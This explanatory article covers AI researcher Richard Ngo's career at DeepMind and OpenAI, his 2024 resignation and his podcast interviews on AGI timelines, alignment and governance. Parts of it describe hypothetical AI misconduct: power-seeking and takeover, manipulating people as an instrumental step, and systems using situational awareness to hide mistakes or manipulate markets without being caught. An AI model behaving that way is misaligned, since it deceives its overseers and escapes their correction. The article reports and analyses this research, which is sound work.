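# Richard Ngo's podcast interviews on AGI risk, OpenAI and his research

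## Richard Ngo's career and the interviews he has given

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher, philosopher and fiction writer. He worked on AI safety at DeepMind, Google's AI company, from 2018 to 2020, and on AI governance at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2024. He now works independently. Much of his influence comes from explaining the field's arguments. He wrote the report *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), co-wrote the paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) and designed an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals. Since 2022 he has given at least six podcast interviews about advanced AI, two while he was at OpenAI and the rest after he resigned.

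Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that performs about as well as humans, or better, across a wide range of tasks. Ngo gave roughly this definition in March 2022 in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an episode of AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk. He conceded that it was imprecise, since nobody yet understands in mechanistic detail how general intelligence works. He said he expects generality to take more than memory. A narrow system can get by on memorised rules of thumb, but one that has to cope with many environments, learn a task from a couple of demonstrations or act coherently for months will keep meeting situations that its stored rules don't cover.

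Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Ngo distinguishes it from making systems more capable. He told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that a model has an alignment problem if it could do what its user wants but doesn't, and a capabilities problem if it can't. AI governance is the rules, institutions and agreements that determine how companies and states build and use advanced AI.

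These systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs score well. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, and in doing so learns to answer questions, write code and so on. In reinforcement learning, a different kind of training, developers reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour. Researchers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback when the rewards are based on people's judgements.

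### From LessWrong to DeepMind

Ngo grew up in Vietnam and New Zealand. In about 2010, while still at high school, he read about the alignment problem on LessWrong, an online forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, but he did almost nothing about it for years. According to The Org's career profile, *Richard Ngo*, he studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford from 2014 to 2017 and took a master's degree in computer science at Cambridge the following year. At Oxford he got involved with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. By his own account, he meandered from there towards AI safety.

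During his master's year, Ngo shifted from consuming knowledge to trying to produce it, even if that only meant summarising new papers and implementing a few of them. In the summer of 2018 he interned at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival. DeepMind's alignment team offered him a job, and he started there as a research engineer that October.

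He spent his first year at DeepMind mostly on engineering and getting up to speed. In his second, he tried to work out what the problem actually was, which he had assumed other people had settled. He wanted to know what people meant by AGI and what the arguments about existential risk (the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) rested on. His colleagues were "more confused about this than I expected", he said in April 2026 on Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu.

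That discovery explains most of what he did next. In 2022 he described his career as a search for the biggest gap in the field. He first thought the gap was in technical work, then in the field's basic concepts, and later in plans for governing AI, and each time he moved towards what he thought was missing.

### The PhD and the offer from OpenAI

DeepMind had hired Ngo as an engineer, but the work he now wanted to do was mostly conceptual. He concedes that he might have been able to do it there, but a PhD would give him more time and freedom. British doctorates can take as little as three years, so he thought he "may as well get a PhD out of it". He left in September 2020, before he had an offer from OpenAI, and went back to Cambridge to work on the philosophy of machine learning, which he says was hardly a field at the time.

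His thesis compared the development of AI with the evolution of human intelligence. The comparison underlies a familiar worry that machines more capable than humans might end up running the planet, as humans did after becoming somewhat more capable than other species. Ngo still counts this as a strong reason to take the problem seriously. He came to rely on it less, because the analogy is most useful when one knows little about what kind of AI people will build, and by then one could study the leading systems directly. That was hard to do at Cambridge, where he had no access to the biggest models and missed the discussions inside the companies.

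OpenAI then offered him a job and encouraged him to drop the PhD, arguing that starting the work mattered more than finishing the degree. He left the PhD in 2021, after about a year. He does not regret starting it. He thinks most of the value of a position comes in the first year or so, and in that year he learned to lead his own research under philosophers of science who knew less about AI than he did but were very careful thinkers.

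Ngo told 80,000 Hours that he chose OpenAI over other groups working on AI safety because people there were excited about the work he wanted to do and, in his view, ready to act on it. That work was high-level thinking about alignment and governance, which few employers were asking for. He also liked his team, then led by Jade Leung. He was talking about his current employer, so some praise would be expected, but his claim that people there were ready to act on his work is specific enough to check against what he wrote when he left.

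### Two companies, two cultures

Ngo remembers DeepMind as quite academic. Many of his colleagues would otherwise have been professors, and DeepMind paid them better to do much the same research. The company pursued many research directions, with one team working on neuroscience and another studying interactions between many AI agents. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was directly involved in choosing which directions to pursue.

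DeepMind did very little work on language. Ngo worked with Jan Leike on early reinforcement learning from human feedback in toy settings, with simulated robots hopping or finding their way through mazes. When researchers did use language, it was to steer agents inside a simulation. Ngo attributes this to a belief among DeepMind's leaders that intelligence needs embodied data, which an agent gets by moving through an environment and acting on it. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg had come from neuroscience, and expected progress to come from better algorithms and from understanding the brain. The company's success at the board game Go supported this view. Its AlphaGo system had improved by playing against itself, so the natural next step was richer environments with more agents.

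This bet was wrong, at least about where the next advances would come from. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Ngo mentioned repeatedly in 2022, had learned from text and could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for. By then, the human-feedback method he had tried on simulated robots had become the main tool of OpenAI's alignment team, which used it to make language models follow instructions. Ngo's account is one engineer's recollection from more than five years later, but Hsu had heard something similar. A senior person at Google DeepMind in California had told him about a "London perspective" that was sceptical of language models. OpenAI also had a multi-agent team for a while, so the two companies' approaches were not entirely opposed.

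Ngo says leaders at both companies were focused on AGI, but OpenAI's ordinary staff took it more seriously than their counterparts and were weirder and more open to wacky ideas. They also had the San Francisco Bay Area habits of moving fast and hating bureaucracy. His life outside work changed just as abruptly. He moved straight into a group house of 25 or 30 people, so large that he couldn't keep track of who lived there, and it later broke up messily.

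The two companies also differed on credentials. DeepMind wanted people with PhDs at the time, and Ngo doubts he could have created a job there like the one he had at OpenAI, where he was the in-house futurist. That job existed because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted a futurist. Altman contacted him on Facebook and then met him fairly regularly, and Ngo told Manifold that he didn't think the role would have come about otherwise. In that role, he didn't face the usual pressure to produce particular kinds of research.

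"Futurist" and "governance researcher" seem to be two descriptions of largely the same job Ngo held at OpenAI, not a promotion from one to the other. In 2022 he presented himself as a governance researcher. He told AXRP that he was leading a team and hiring for it, and he told 80,000 Hours that he split his time between governance and alignment. The Metagame's *The Case For Virtue Ethics In The Age of AGI*, an interview from after his departure, describes him as a futurist on the governance team for three years, which is nearly his whole time there.

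### Why he left

Ngo announced his resignation on Wednesday 13 November 2024, in a message to colleagues that he also posted publicly. He wrote that he had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", and that these made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* published the message that day. OpenAI's stated mission was to make AGI go well. According to the longer extracts in Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission*, Ngo thought the "making AGI" part was well on track, but he and others had gradually realised how hard it was to contribute reliably to the "go well" part, especially to preventing existential risks.

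He did not say which events he meant, but several could fit. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and soon reinstated him. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's research on aligning very advanced AI, both left, and Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Miles Brundage, Ngo's boss, announced in October that he was leaving, according to Meyer (2024) in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. OpenAI disbanded Brundage's AGI Readiness team at the same time and moved its members elsewhere, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong. Ngo followed three weeks later.

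Ngo wrote that no single thing had driven the decision and that he had really enjoyed his time at the company, so it would be wrong to read the message as a denunciation. But he had joined because he believed that people at OpenAI would act on this kind of thinking, and by 2024 he was no longer confident that his work there did any good. He may have changed his mind about the company, or about how much anyone in his position could achieve. The message supports either reading, and both are probably partly true.

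He told colleagues that he planned to do "mostly-independent" research and was not immediately looking for another job. By 2026 he hoped to continue this way indefinitely. *Richard Ngo*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, gives his subject as multi-agent intelligence, the study of how smaller agents combine into larger ones. He stays outside institutions because he thinks they constrain thought even when the pressure is subtle. He points out that tenured professors can in theory work on anything but mostly continue what they were doing before tenure. Other researchers know more than he does about theoretical machine learning or economics, so he hopes his advantage will be the freedom to "think the unpublishable thoughts for long enough" that some of them become publishable.

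### His mistakes and his advice

The first mistake he admitted in 2022 was also about conformity. He thinks he was too conformist as an undergraduate, which kept him from working on problems he already agreed were important. He got his first job in alignment eight years after reading about it. Some of the delay was due to local custom. He says British students tend to leave research until their master's degree, whereas Americans often find research internships in their first or second year. He sees no good reason why he couldn't have started earlier.

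His other regret is that he didn't keep up with new technical results once he was busy with a job. He suspects this is common in AI safety because abstract arguments draw people into the field, so it attracts people who like them and are a bit less curious about how last month's result was achieved. They then underrate how often detailed technical knowledge sparks an idea or changes how they see a problem.

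The advice he gave 80,000 Hours follows from this. He recommended starting with hands-on work, spending a lot of time looking at real systems, and branching out into theory when something puzzling turns up. He also recommended following curiosity, because people do their best work on things they are obsessed with, and it is hard to force oneself to study a dull subject, especially when young. He advised against overrating the PhD. Machine learning was so short of talent in 2022 that OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival AI company, were open to research leads without doctorates, and sometimes without any degree. He held his view on PhDs loosely, since plenty of people drop out of them anyway.

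Ngo said that his path was unusual and that it was hard to draw general lessons from it. His remarks about credentials also describe the job market of late 2022, so they may be out of date. His advice to begin with real systems is better supported, because he explains why it would help and because it goes against his own preference for abstraction. His engineering years gave him some experience with such systems. On AXRP he compared his research to bungee jumping, in which he goes as high as he can into abstraction, drops down to touch the ground, and tries to carry what he found there back up.

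### The interviews

Ngo was an OpenAI employee when he gave both of his 2022 interviews, and some of his answers reflect this. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host, asked whether he wanted AI capabilities to advance faster or slower. Ngo replied that the line between safety research and capabilities research was blurry, and that he wanted machine learning to become more of a science. That is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't answer the question about speed. The interview took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it doesn't reflect the public reaction that followed.

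Ngo had no employer to consider when he gave the later interviews. Daniel Faggella questioned him about the far future in The Trajectory's *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, which the podcast directory Podm8 dates to 25 April 2025. Sabrina Halper's interview, Metacast's *Life After AGI* (2025), is mostly about how AGI might change ordinary life, with a few minutes on why he left OpenAI. TuneIn dates the conversation with Hsu to 9 April 2026.

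| Date | Show | Host | Ngo's job at the time | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | AXRP | Daniel Filan | Governance and forecasting, OpenAI | What AGI is, when it might arrive, and his debate with the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| December 2022 | 80,000 Hours | Rob Wiblin | Governance team, OpenAI | Language models, how AI could become misaligned, regulation |
| April 2025 | The Trajectory | Daniel Faggella | Independent researcher | Which posthuman futures would be good ones |
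| November 2025 | *Life After AGI* (Metacast) | Sabrina Halper | Independent researcher | Work, relationships and politics after AGI |
| April 2026 | Manifold | Steve Hsu | Independent researcher | DeepMind and OpenAI, AI risk, his current research |
| Undated, after November 2024 | The Metagame | – | Independent researcher | Virtue ethics, cooperation, working with Altman |

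## The AXRP interview, March 2022: timelines and the disagreement with Yudkowsky

Daniel Filan interviewed Ngo for AXRP in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Filan asked why AGI would be a big deal, and Ngo answered with a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists think 1,000 times faster, with computers sped up to match. In six months of calendar time, each of them would get through 500 years of thought. Ngo asked listeners to consider how far science and technology have come in the past 500 years, starting from a time before the telescope.

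He admitted that these scientists would find it harder to engage with the outside world. That is a serious limit, because cells and clinical trials don't speed up when the researcher does. But he concluded only that it would be "kind of wild" to see anywhere near that much progress within years or decades, which is a weaker claim than the arithmetic suggests. Five centuries of progress in 20 years would be 40 times slower than the thought experiment implies, but still faster than any progress in history.

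Ngo also explained why he expected AGI. Neural networks differ from brains in many ways, but he thought it overconfident to assume that they would stay much less capable once they used as much computation as a brain, or even as all the brains in human history. He expected computers to reach those levels within decades. He also disliked the usual story of AI as a series of revolutions. Researchers built the first artificial neurons before the field had a name, and for about 70 years networks have improved as people added computing power, with relatively few big changes to the algorithms.

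Filan objected that AI systems at the time seemed to be matching patterns rather than reasoning. Ngo agreed that AGI would need real reasoning. But he thought people underrate how much of their own thinking is pattern matching, such as when scientists borrow metaphors from other fields or mathematicians picture numbers as objects. He suspected that explicit reasoning is also a kind of pattern matching, so it might not need a new type of network.

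### When, and how suddenly

Ngo had no strong view about when AGI would arrive. He largely deferred to a report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, and remembered the report's median as about 2045 or 2050. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain. Ngo later told 80,000 Hours that Cotra used several biological comparisons as anchors, including the computation a brain does over a lifetime.

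He put wide uncertainty around that median because past predictions about technology have been wrong in both directions. About two years before they achieved powered flight, the Wright brothers thought it was 50 years away, and Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as moonshine shortly before the key breakthroughs. But people 50 years ago expected far more from rockets and nuclear power than they got, because they could easily see one promising path but not the obstacles.

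A panel polled four years later gave similar dates for a harder milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Ngo's AGI only has to do about as well as humans across a wide range of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) that its median expert said 2050 and its median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047. Both answers assume that the milestone comes this century. Since the panel was forecasting something harder, it probably expected AGI in Ngo's sense sooner than he had.

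Ngo was more definite about the ramp-up, which he expected to be noticeable and significant, though he couldn't say whether it would last more than a couple of years. His main concern was whether it would happen faster than people could respond. The world needed decades to take global warming seriously, and even the coronavirus took months or years to change people's thinking. He concluded that nobody would react fast enough unless preparation started early.

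He also wanted to know which warning signs people take seriously and which they dismiss. By 2026 there was some evidence on this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that slowing AI development became front-page news in the United States that summer, and say a chart of AI progress had already helped build support for a slowdown. People noticed the ramp-up, but Ngo was worried about the harder part, whether institutions could act in time.

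### Minutes, hours, days

That chart measures something very close to what Ngo predicted on AXRP. He expected AGI to be a matter of degree, with companies releasing systems that beat humans at a wide range of tasks lasting five minutes, then an hour, then possibly a day. AI would manage the "strategically vital" work that takes six months or a year, such as long-term research or starting a company, only later. He also guessed that each tenfold increase in task length would be about as hard as the one before. He later called this way of grading systems t-AGI, where t is the length of time over which the AI can match people.

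Later in 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Ngo told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to find a task that a person could do in one to three seconds and a language model couldn't. Such tasks were easier to find among those that take a person one to five minutes, and he expected the time threshold to "go up and up".

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has since turned a similar idea into a measurement. It times skilled professionals on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. It also reported that agents seem to struggle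 more with stringing actions together than with any single step, which fits Ngo's picture well.

METR (2026) estimated that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes about 21 months and 14 months respectively. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's at about two hours and 17 minutes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These figures are for software tasks that the models complete about half the time, a lower bar than Ngo had in mind when he talked about seconds, but horizons have lengthened as he predicted.

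Exponential growth does not by itself show that each tenfold step is equally hard. METR's standard formula assumes something very like it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers that METR fits for each model. Every doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β, so the formula can't show a range of times over which longer tasks are no harder. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling has the same effect. They used METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks to work out each task's difficulty, mainly from which AIs could solve it, and then looked at how difficulty rises with human time.

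Ngo's guess mostly holds. Difficulty rises by a nearly constant amount with each tenfold increase in task length across most of the range, but it hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks beyond this range should follow the same trend.

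METR's time horizon measurements are rough. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

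The weak point in Ngo's prediction is the phrase "a wide range of tasks". METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, and most work isn't like that. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which human time poorly predicted AI success, including one on video understanding and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

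METR has started to test for this gap. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", includes longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

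Six months of work is about 26 weeks, or 4.7 doublings beyond a single week. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, which Faisal also reports, AI would have a 50% chance of completing a six-month software project by about spring 2028. That is far earlier than Ngo's 2045 or 2050, but the six-month tasks he named were research and founding companies, which depend on judgement much more than METR's software tasks do. His ordering has held up well for work that can be checked, but it is not yet clear whether the last steps will come as steadily.

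### Obedience, and who gets obeyed

Filan asked what would happen if AGI went badly. Ngo said that the AGI would gain power over everyone, meaning it would decide how the world goes without deferring to humans. He couldn't say what would follow, but he thought people should be about as afraid of AGI as gorillas should have been of humans. Some gorillas might end up doing well, but they had no strong reason to expect that in advance.

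Ngo gave two reasons why somebody might build such a thing on purpose. People find it hard to believe that a bigger version of a familiar system will behave in a qualitatively different way, and those who do believe it may cut corners because they fear a rival company or country. A problem underlying both is that AI developers understand their models far less well than engineers understand an aeroplane. Developers set up the training algorithm, which does most of the designing.

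Ngo used "aligned" to mean roughly obedient. An aligned system follows the intention behind an instruction and then returns for further instructions. He used "misaligned" to mean roughly power-seeking, whether the system wants power for some further goal or for its own sake. He discussed how training might produce such a system in an interview later that year.

Filan objected that perfectly obedient AI would be very useful to tyrants. Ngo found the prospect worrying but replied that a system needn't obey just anyone. Ideally, developers could train it to obey people with the right credentials, such as having been democratically elected, and only within limits. The alternative is to align AI with humanity as a whole or with moral truth, and he was pessimistic about having to solve ethics as well as alignment. He preferred to rely on existing political institutions rather than ask engineers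 to work out politics from first principles.

This division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't make the tyrant problem smaller, because somebody has to decide whose credentials count, and the company that trains the model is well placed to decide in its own favour. Ngo accepted that governance would have to deal with this. He mentioned Cullen O'Keefe's work on windfall clauses, which are ways to redistribute the benefits from AGI.

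He also said that roughly 50% of his worry about existential risk was about alignment, 25% about governance failures related to alignment, and 25% about straightforward misuse or conflicts that major technological change might spark. These shares don't tell us how likely he thought a catastrophe was. Tyrants with obedient AI would presumably fall mostly in the last category, and someone who trusts institutions less than Ngo did would give that category a larger share.

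### What Ngo accepts from Yudkowsky, and what he disputes

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to argue that AGI might threaten human survival, and he is much more pessimistic than Ngo about preventing it. The two had debated the question in writing in 2021. On AXRP, Ngo said they agreed much more than a reader of the debate might expect.

Ngo accepts that there is something fundamentally dangerous about intelligence. An obedient AI that is given a distant goal has to work out intermediate steps and achieve those first, which is instrumental reasoning. Those steps can include persuading or manipulating people. An aligned AI has to reason this way about everything except people, and Ngo thinks Yudkowsky is "totally right" that this exception becomes more and more unnatural as the AI gets better at such reasoning. The same problem applies to abstraction. Developers want an AI to generalise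 creatively about how the world works, but not from the small goal they gave it to a much larger one.

They disagree about when this starts to apply. Ngo grants that it may be incredibly hard to prevent as intelligence becomes extremely high, but he doubts that the same is true for a system that is slightly, or even significantly, better than humans at jobs such as research. He treats agency as a set of separate qualities, such as planning, self-awareness, coherence and the scale of a system's goals, and a system could have a lot of one and little of another. He compares reasoning from perfect rationality to designing a train by asking what happens as it nears the speed of light.

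Filan objected that if a person can think of treating humans as tools, a smarter AI can too. Ngo replied that the question is whether the AI would want to. He argued that training shapes motives messily, through many small adjustments. In a stylised sense, he said, breeding rewards dogs for taking over the world, yet dogs don't want to. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because no dog could have taken over the world, so breeders never had the chance to reward one for trying. An AI that can form and carry out such plans during training could be rewarded for them.

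Yudkowsky's side of the argument is in *Ngo and Yudkowsky on Alignment Difficulty* (2021). Ngo had explored the idea of AI that solves scientific problems without pursuing goals of its own in the world. Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in the search for plans powerful enough to work, so it remains even if the AI only proposes a plan and a human carries it out. In his view, an AI capable of saving the world from other AIs would already have to be good at this search. If he is right, the middle range Ngo hopes for is either very narrow or too weak to be useful.

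The debate changed Ngo's mind in two ways. Trying to explain his optimism about governance showed him how little detail he had behind it, so he began a governance research agenda. He also came to think he had underestimated how much Yudkowsky's position depends on a few deep abstractions that fit together. He and others had searched hard through Yudkowsky's writing on utility functions (mathematical descriptions of what an agent prefers) for a precise argument about AGI and had not found one. He now reads those passages as pointing towards a theory that nobody has yet written. That reading is generous to Yudkowsky, but it also means that no one can check the theory's claims about systems just above human level.

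### AI that does alignment research

Even if slightly superhuman AI is safe, a more dangerous kind may follow. Yudkowsky's answer is a pivotal act, a drastic step that stops anyone from building the dangerous kind. His example was melting every GPU (the chips that train AI) on Earth. Ngo preferred less dramatic approaches, such as AI that could help with the mathematics of alignment or help people give models better feedback. He also thought highly capable AI might frighten governments into slowing down, and that the measures they would need were not so different from today's monitoring of uranium enrichment.

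He hoped that AI would get good at this research before it got good at seizing power. Evolution made humans good at expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, but not especially good at mathematics or at reasoning about alignment. AI trained in a different way might surpass us at mathematics and alignment reasoning first.

Filan pointed out that useful safety research needs skilled planning and an understanding of people, which together might be enough to make a system treat people as tools. Ngo agreed that this rules out telling an AI to solve alignment on its own. He hoped instead for better supervision or a deeper understanding of how these systems develop, though he wasn't counting on interpretability to provide that understanding. Researchers can read and change every artificial neuron, but architectures change every couple of years, and he couldn't see how interpretability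 research would keep pace with the largest models. He admitted that he couldn't name a specific proposal that would work right away.

By 2026 researchers could test part of this hope. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

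*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models choose what to work on by showing them 92 pairs of safety proposals and asking which in each pair was better. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. Newer models did no better. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November as *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

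These results fit what METR found with its judgement tasks. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as Newsroom America notes, so it suits mathematics, Ngo's example. It helps less with deciding whether a safety proposal addresses the right problem. So AI can already do much of the labour in alignment research, but people still have to direct it. Neither study measured power-seeking, so they can't confirm the order Ngo hoped for. That order also depends on what companies train AI to do, and they have commercial reasons to train it to act in the world as well as to prove theorems.

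### Asking what removes the pressure

Ngo's main complaint about his own field also concerned how safety proposals are judged. He thought Yudkowsky's camp reasoned too much about ideal agents, but that many alignment researchers with a machine learning background made the opposite mistake and underestimated optimisation pressure, the push that training exerts on a system towards whatever scores well. He said many proposals block the most obvious route from that pressure to bad behaviour and leave other routes open. He wanted each proposal to show which part of it prevents the bad behaviour.

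Ngo and Filan spent more time on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning than on any of his other examples. In this scheme, which is closely associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a person has a goal and the AI has to help achieve it without knowing what it is. The AI watches what the person does, infers what they want and acts on its best guess. The scheme is attractive because an AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them and to accept correction.

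Ngo objects that an AI that is uncertain about human preferences will defer to people only if it already cares about satisfying those preferences. Something in training has to make it care, and uncertainty alone doesn't do that. If training still rewards the AI for doing well and penalizes it for doing badly, the original problem remains. The scheme does add a model of how people choose, which lets the AI infer what they want from what they do. That model could be what makes the scheme work, but the ones Ngo had seen were very simple. Most assumed that people choose what they want, apart from some random error. He didn't show that a better model is impossible, so his criticism is more a challenge to the scheme's supporters than a refutation.

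He said the most obvious example was probably myopia, the idea of building AI that cares only about the near future. If a system is highly competent over long periods, something in its training must have made it so, and he hadn't seen how that could happen without the system also coming to pursue long-term goals. He viewed Paul Christiano's work on amplification, which breaks hard tasks into parts that people can handle, more favourably because he could at least name the ideas behind it. One is that imitating humans may get an AI a very long way without being as dangerous as optimising for a target. He didn't think this came close to a complete solution.

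Filan also asked about dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, even if each is aligned. Ngo conceded that having many agents makes things harder, but he wanted researchers to solve the case of a single system first. He argued that copies of an aligned model should be aligned too, and that systems at least as capable as humans shouldn't make obvious coordination mistakes, so people could leave much of the problem to them. He compared the problem to geopolitics, which is hard but goes better now than it did a few hundred years ago. His own research has since moved to multi-agent intelligence.

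## The 80,000 Hours interview, December 2022: language models, misalignment and regulation

On AXRP, Ngo had said little about how ordinary training could produce an AI that seeks power. He explained this later in 2022, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, drawing mostly on a paper he had drafted that August. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) assumes that companies will build AGI by training a large network and then adjusting it with human feedback, as they do with chatbots. Earlier arguments about AI risk were much more abstract. Ngo thought that was reasonable for people writing before deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) took over the field, but he wanted an argument that researchers could test.

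He told Wiblin that a system that can handle tasks it never trained on, such as running a company, probably works out which actions lead to which outcomes. The better it gets at this, he argued, the more it matters which outcomes it aims for, because its plans might include deceiving or harming people. He found a system that mostly copies its training data much less worrying, so his level of concern about language models depended largely on whether they were only copying.

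### Predicting the next word

Ngo said the most common and important misconception about machine learning is that it's meaningless to talk about a language model trying to achieve anything, because developers train it only to predict the next word. Some people dismiss the worry for this reason. Training rewards a network for predicting well, but it doesn't determine how the network does it. The network might plan ahead, or reason about how a person would respond. Ngo didn't claim that the models of 2022 did either, only that nobody could rule it out. As an analogy, Wiblin said that if he had to predict Ngo's next word, he might study machine learning until he understood what Ngo was talking about.

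Ngo's favourite evidence was a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, which he remembered by an earlier title about moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Their editing method, ROME, treats a layer of the network as a memory that returns facts about a subject, and makes one small change to the layer's weights:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

W is the layer's existing grid of weights. The researchers choose the vectors u and v so that the internal signal for "Eiffel Tower" brings up Rome, while most other subjects still bring up what they did before. By Ngo's account, the edited model's other answers were also consistent with the tower being in Rome. In them, the Colosseum was visible from the tower and pizza was sold nearby, and the directions from Berlin went by train to Rome via Switzerland. Ngo thought that applying an isolated fact in new situations is almost the definition of understanding it.

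This evidence was weaker than it looked. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of about 5,000 edits to measure how often related facts change too. It counted only edits that had taken hold, and only questions about facts the model had known beforehand. Even so, ROME and two similar methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. Ngo's examples combine the new fact with something the model already knows about Rome. After ROME's edits, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, answered questions of that type correctly about 38% of the time. Logical consequences were also harder to carry over for famous subjects, and the Eiffel Tower is very famous. Researchers were still working on the problem in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*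 (2026) appeared.

A failed edit could mean that the model has no connected picture of the world, or that the edit changed the fact in one place and missed it in others. Another result from Cohen and colleagues favours the second explanation. When they left the weights unchanged and asked LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, to imagine that the new fact was true, it scored 29 points higher than it did with ROME. So even a fairly small model can often work out what follows from a fact in its prompt.

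ROME doesn't show that a model stores a fact in one place and derives everything else from it. Ngo's general point still holds, since it never depended on ROME, and it now has better support. In a later version of their paper, Ngo and colleagues cite 2023 work in which researchers analysed transformers, the type of network behind language models, and found that they had learned, without being programmed to, a simple optimisation procedure for making predictions.

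Wiblin asked whether one could find the neuron for deception and flip it, as ROME had flipped Paris to Rome. Ngo said this would be very exciting, but that there might be 20 such neurons, or the network's concept of deception might only resemble the human one. The work on ripple effects adds another difficulty, since an edit can succeed on the exact case researchers test and change little else.

### From rewards to goals

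Ngo began his argument about misalignment with what neural networks represent. Researchers had found neurons that respond to pictures of cats or dogs, and DeepMind had found that an agent playing Capture the Flag represented whether its flag was at its home base. Ngo expected more general systems to represent outcomes in the world, such as a person being happy with their work, and to pursue the ones that training had rewarded.

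He didn't expect an AI to have a single overriding goal, at least early on. People want food, exercise and respect without any one of these being a means to the others, and he thought an AI might similarly learn both to obey and to hide its mistakes, because each had sometimes earned it a reward. That is a bit worrying but sounds fixable, since developers could keep training until only the goals they want are left.

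Ngo thought this wouldn't work reliably because of situational awareness, a term he took from Ajeya Cotra for the ability to apply general knowledge to one's own circumstances. Useful assistants need it, because they have to know what they can do and what people expect of them. But a system that knows who checks its work, and how, can hide mistakes far better than one that hides them by reflex, as a small child does. Ngo gave the example of an AI that trades shares. A crude system that manipulates the market will probably get caught, but one with situational awareness could stick to manipulation that nobody detects, so penalties would teach it to be subtle.

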